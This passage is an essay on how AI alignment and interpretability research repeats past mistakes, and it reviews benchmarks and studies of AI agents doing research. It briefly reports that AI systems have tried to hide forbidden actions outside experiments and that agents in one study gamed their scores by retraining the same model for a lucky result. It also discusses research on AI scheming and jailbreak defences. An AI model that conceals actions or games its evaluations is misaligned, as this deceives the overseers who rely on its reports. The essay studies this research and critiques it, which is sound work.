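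Autoencoders do not count as a dead end so far, because many people still use and improve them. The field published evidence of their disappointing practical results about a year and a half after they first became popular. That is quick compared with the heart attack textbooks, although researchers could have had a warning sooner from random baselines on larger models.

### Two communities studying the same networks

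The dispute between interpretability researchers and language-processing researchers is a better example of newcomers lacking existing knowledge. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language-processing researchers had been publishing analyses of what happens inside neural networks since 2016, and by 2018 they had a popular workshop of their own. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in research on images, and moved to language models in 2021. Many who joined it came through the alignment community and had no background in language processing. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing, for the same safety reasons as MIRI. Many language-processing researchers did not know that the new community existed.

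When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, the older community found much of the work familiar. Yonatan Belinkov complained in 2023 that one prominent paper did not engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Another example is activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a network into another to see how the answer changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

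Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and some of their evidence is social media posts by people who felt overlooked. But they also describe original work by the newcomers that excited language-processing researchers. One example was the discovery of induction heads, components that work with others to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

Reinventing a useful technique wastes some time, but missing its known flaws does more damage. The older community had already learned that probes need proper baselines, and that finding information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the same criticisms apply to autoencoders.

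Many newcomers did not know these lessons. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials and guides often began their account of earlier research in 2021 or 2022, so beginners who relied on them would have missed the debates about probes. This is the closest interpretability has recently come to losing knowledge. But the people who had the knowledge were still working nearby, so it was much easier to recover than if they had retired. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, think the clash eventually led to a productive dialogue in which both sides re-examined their methods. The careful baselines of 2025 fit that view, since Nanda worked on both the study of 113 tasks and Google DeepMind's negative results.

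### Ape language and AI scheming

Alignment researchers can also repeat the mistakes of fields unrelated to computing. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned signs from American Sign Language, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found Nim had mostly been copying signs his teachers had just made, usually to get something he wanted. Terrace published this in 1979, and support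 for research on ape language declined sharply.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They think researchers too readily attribute human motives to AI systems, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that a small set of overlapping authors has written most of the papers. These authors belong to a close community that has long argued that very powerful AI could arrive soon, which creates a risk of bias and groupthink. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

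The analogy is a good reason to examine the evidence, but it cannot settle whether AI systems scheme. AI researchers can run much better experiments than Terrace could, because they can repeat a test a thousand times with one sentence changed and look for signs of a motive in the model's internal activity. The worry has also become harder to dismiss, because AI systems have since tried to hide forbidden actions outside any experiment, as Lindsey reports, whereas the apes never learned to hold a conversation. An attempt to hide one action is still weaker evidence than a consistent long-term plan, so the call for clear definitions and control conditions still applies.

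Many of the people studying scheming probably did not know the history of Nim and Washoe, because it belongs to psychology and linguistics, but they did not need it to see that a striking transcript must be compared with a control condition. Anyone trained in experimental science has learned this, so researchers who left out the control condition ignored a lesson they already knew.

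## Experiments with AI systems as new researchers

AI agents now do part of alignment research, which makes them newcomers to the field in a sense. A language model is trained on far more papers than any student reads, but it has had no supervisor and no access to lore that researchers never wrote down. Most of its information about research comes from published text, which leaves out many failed experiments. It could therefore have better information about a field's successes than about its dead ends.

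The "null result gap" is a proposed measure of how misleading such a record is: the share of claims presented as successful minus the share that hold up when someone checks them. In psychology, about 92 percent of papers report support for their hypothesis. A large project published in 2015 tried to replicate findings from 2008, and 36 percent held up. The gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The subtraction is rough, because nearly all the studies in that project had originally reported a positive result. If 92 of every 100 claims are presented as successes and 36 percent of those hold up, only 33 hold up and the gap is 0.59. The proposal also includes figures for how much AI systems trained on such a record would amplify the gap, but these are assumed rather than measured. Models are also trained on the failed replications, so the gap may understate what they have learned. Finding out whether it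 does requires testing them on research decisions.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell a strong safety proposal from a weak one before anyone runs it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, most of them derived from real proposals for Anthropic's fellows. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

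Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 clear cases, pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. For this estimate, they usually had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Agreement was 83 percent on pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these.

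The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, and the worst did so on about 41 percent. Guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. If all 19 models had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 60 percent with a probability of roughly 40 percent. Fable 5 scored 48 percent when set to think briefly and 60 percent at maximum effort, which is better evidence that its top score was not just luck.

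Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both performed near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the errors have little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs with proposals from different questions, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. A model that can ignore the question might therefore do considerably better.

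A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought neither side had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores and change some of the experts' choices.

Before discussion and filtering, the experts' agreement was 53 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 23 percent of cases, the researchers expected different results, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in only 9 percent, one was unaware of relevant earlier work. More knowledge of past failures would therefore have settled some of these disagreements directly, and perhaps some of those about expected results, but many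 were about what matters most or came from misreading the proposal.

Nobody carried out the proposals in the 92 pairs, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would have worked. If experts share a mistaken expectation, as many did about matrix multiplication, a model that predicts the result correctly loses points. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR. Its labels come from reviewers' soundness scores, so doing well on it would also mainly mean agreeing with people.

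### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring models on results. It has eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, a "Researcher" has 40 hours on one graphics processor to get the best score it can. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher then decides what to try next. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

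They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. Each task had at least two experts, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with that standard by its compute multiplier:

compute the expert needed / compute the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results vary greatly between them. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

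The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result.

Part of that speed could come from knowing which experiments would fail. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. On their scale, predicting the last score again gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training keeps the error from going below about 0.21. Current models have closed about half the gap between those two figures, so they can predict a fair amount about the results but still have to run many experiments to learn them.

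Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to see how much the score varied by chance, a weakness the Glasgow physicists would have recognised. The strongest human experts began with this check and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model also tended to put several changes into one experiment, which makes it harder to tell which of them failed.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs had none either. The human experts also invented nothing by this standard, so the tasks may reward combining known methods well. That skill would be worth less in a field whose known methods have mostly failed.

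### Why the two results are compatible

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but about level with the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn report its result separately, with a multiplier of 1.12. The same model was used in both tests, so the contrast between them can't be explained only by one test using better models.

In TASTE, a model reads two proposals, decides once and never learns how either would have turned out. But in TasteVal, it can try a bad idea, see a poor score within hours and drop it. An agent that knows little about past dead ends can still do well on TasteVal if it recognises new ones quickly. TasteVal also gives the agent a set problem and a reliable score, whereas judging a safety proposal includes judging whether its question matters.

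Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much seeing the score contributes by hiding it in versions of four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Still, the drops are what one would expect if quick feedback makes up for missing knowledge.

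*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found similar results in biology. It took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked agents what to do next. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. The best agent met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria. Opus 5.5, which had beaten the experts in TasteVal, met 40.5 percent. It had to choose without seeing what its choice would produce. One-sentence hints helped, so the agents seem to have had relevant knowledge that they did not apply. However, the criteria are based on what the laboratories decided, and other choices might have been just as good.

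*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading researcher in political science. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This difference between designing studies and picking questions is similar to the one between TasteVal and TASTE.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on concrete approaches and expected success. This is roughly what one would expect from a newcomer who had read the literature but never tried any of the ideas in it. Published papers are an imperfect standard, though, because a model's idea that a team tried and abandoned in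 2026 looks the same as one that nobody thought of.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most research jobs have no score to maximize. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been testing models on tasks its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and graphic design. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models met 65 percent of the standard on average.

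The November round covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that stops at its first attempt never discovers that attempt's flaws, and one that overrates its work has little reason to try again. In TasteVal, the rising or falling score would have corrected both habits. Epoch judged the models by what it expects of its own staff, so other employers might be more or less satisfied.

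### Agents that see each other's failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on actual alignment research, using problems that benchmarks can measure. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The score was the average share of the possible improvement achieved on three to five benchmarks, or zero if any benchmark did not improve.

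The agents saw each other's failed attempts. Every scored method went onto a shared forum with its code, and a leaderboard ranked them all. Each agent also kept a file of what it had tried. Before training, it had to write a short paper describing the method and why it expected the method to work, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. This resembles a registered report, except that the agent had no choice about publishing, so it could not leave a scored failure unpublished. But a paper written before the result can't explain why the method failed, so a later agent would have to work that out from the code and scores.

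Chen and colleagues then removed parts of this system, one run at a time, while the agents worked on sycophancy. The scores are for the best method among the first 150:

| Shared forum | Internet | Literature review | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

Agents that could not see one another's results scored about six points lower. However, each score comes from a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than this. The forum also contained successes, which agents could copy and extend, so even a reliable drop would not show that seeing the failures had helped.

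No published experiment seems to have tested whether a record of failures helps AI agents by giving a log of failed attempts to some agents, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, because agents can repeat the same task many times. A third group could receive the log with a diagnosis of each failure, which would show whether knowing why an attempt failed helps agents more than knowing only that it failed.

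For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the agents could learn from about 150 attempts while the people could not revise their ideas after a test.

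On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact. People with relevant experience often could not tell in advance what would work either. The agents may have done better mostly because they could fail 100 times in two days.

Starting the agents from different human ideas did not keep their methods varied. In one set of runs on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), five agents each began with a different human idea but lost the extra variety within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, their ideas were about as varied as if 92 percent came from one family of methods and the rest from a second. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods followed the same approach from a 2023 paper.

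Zollman's model suggests that agents who share everything may drop good options too early. Chen and colleagues found no sign that more varied searches did better, and on two problems the agents changed their main approach when another approach scored higher. But the study could only compare methods that at least one agent had tried. If the literature had wrongly led every agent to avoid an approach, the leaderboard would not show the mistake.

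A complete record also makes some kinds of false success easier to catch. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model to get a higher score by chance. The earlier attempts were on record, which is rarely the case for human researchers.

A record can still mislead if the test behind it is too narrow. When one team of agents worked against a single benchmark for hidden malicious instructions, its best method achieved 71 percent of the possible improvement. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the method achieved 2 percent on one and made the model worse by 12 percent on the other. A newcomer who read only the first score would wrongly record the method as a success. Many alignment problems, such as finding out whether a very capable system is hiding something, have no agreed benchmark, and Chen and colleagues say that their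 results may not carry over to these problems.

### Training models on failed experiments

Chemists have kept better records of failure than most researchers, because laboratory notebooks include the reactions that did not work. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College and Purdue University used such notebooks to train a program to predict whether a mixture of ingredients would form crystals at a given temperature and acidity. They had nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them unpublished.

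They then tried the program on ingredients it had not seen. Its recommended conditions produced crystals 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. They also converted its predictions into simple rules that chemists could read and test, so training on the failures had produced possible explanations as well as predictions. But they mainly compared the program with chemists, not with the same program trained without the failures, so the result does not show how much the failures contributed.

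Language models need a different method because they normally learn by imitating correct answers, and a failed reaction doesn't supply one. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Alessandra Toniato and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes a model for the answers it produces. The model could then learn from failed reactions which answers to avoid. In a controlled dataset, this worked with as few as 20 successful reactions, as long as there were at least 40 times as many failures. Results on a more realistic set of laboratory screenings were consistent with this. The benefit was greatest where successes were scarce, as they usually are in a new field.

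Reactions are unusually easy to learn from because they are recorded in a standard form, thousands of them differ in only a few conditions, and people can easily agree on whether crystals formed. An abandoned alignment project may have a unique set-up and an unclear result, so a thousand of them would make a worse dataset. The 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' agents are more like the reaction data, since they have written descriptions, comparable training budgets and, where they reached the evaluator, scores. A model trained on these methods might learn to predict which fixes for sycophancy will fail, but the methods contain nothing about problems that nobody can yet measure.
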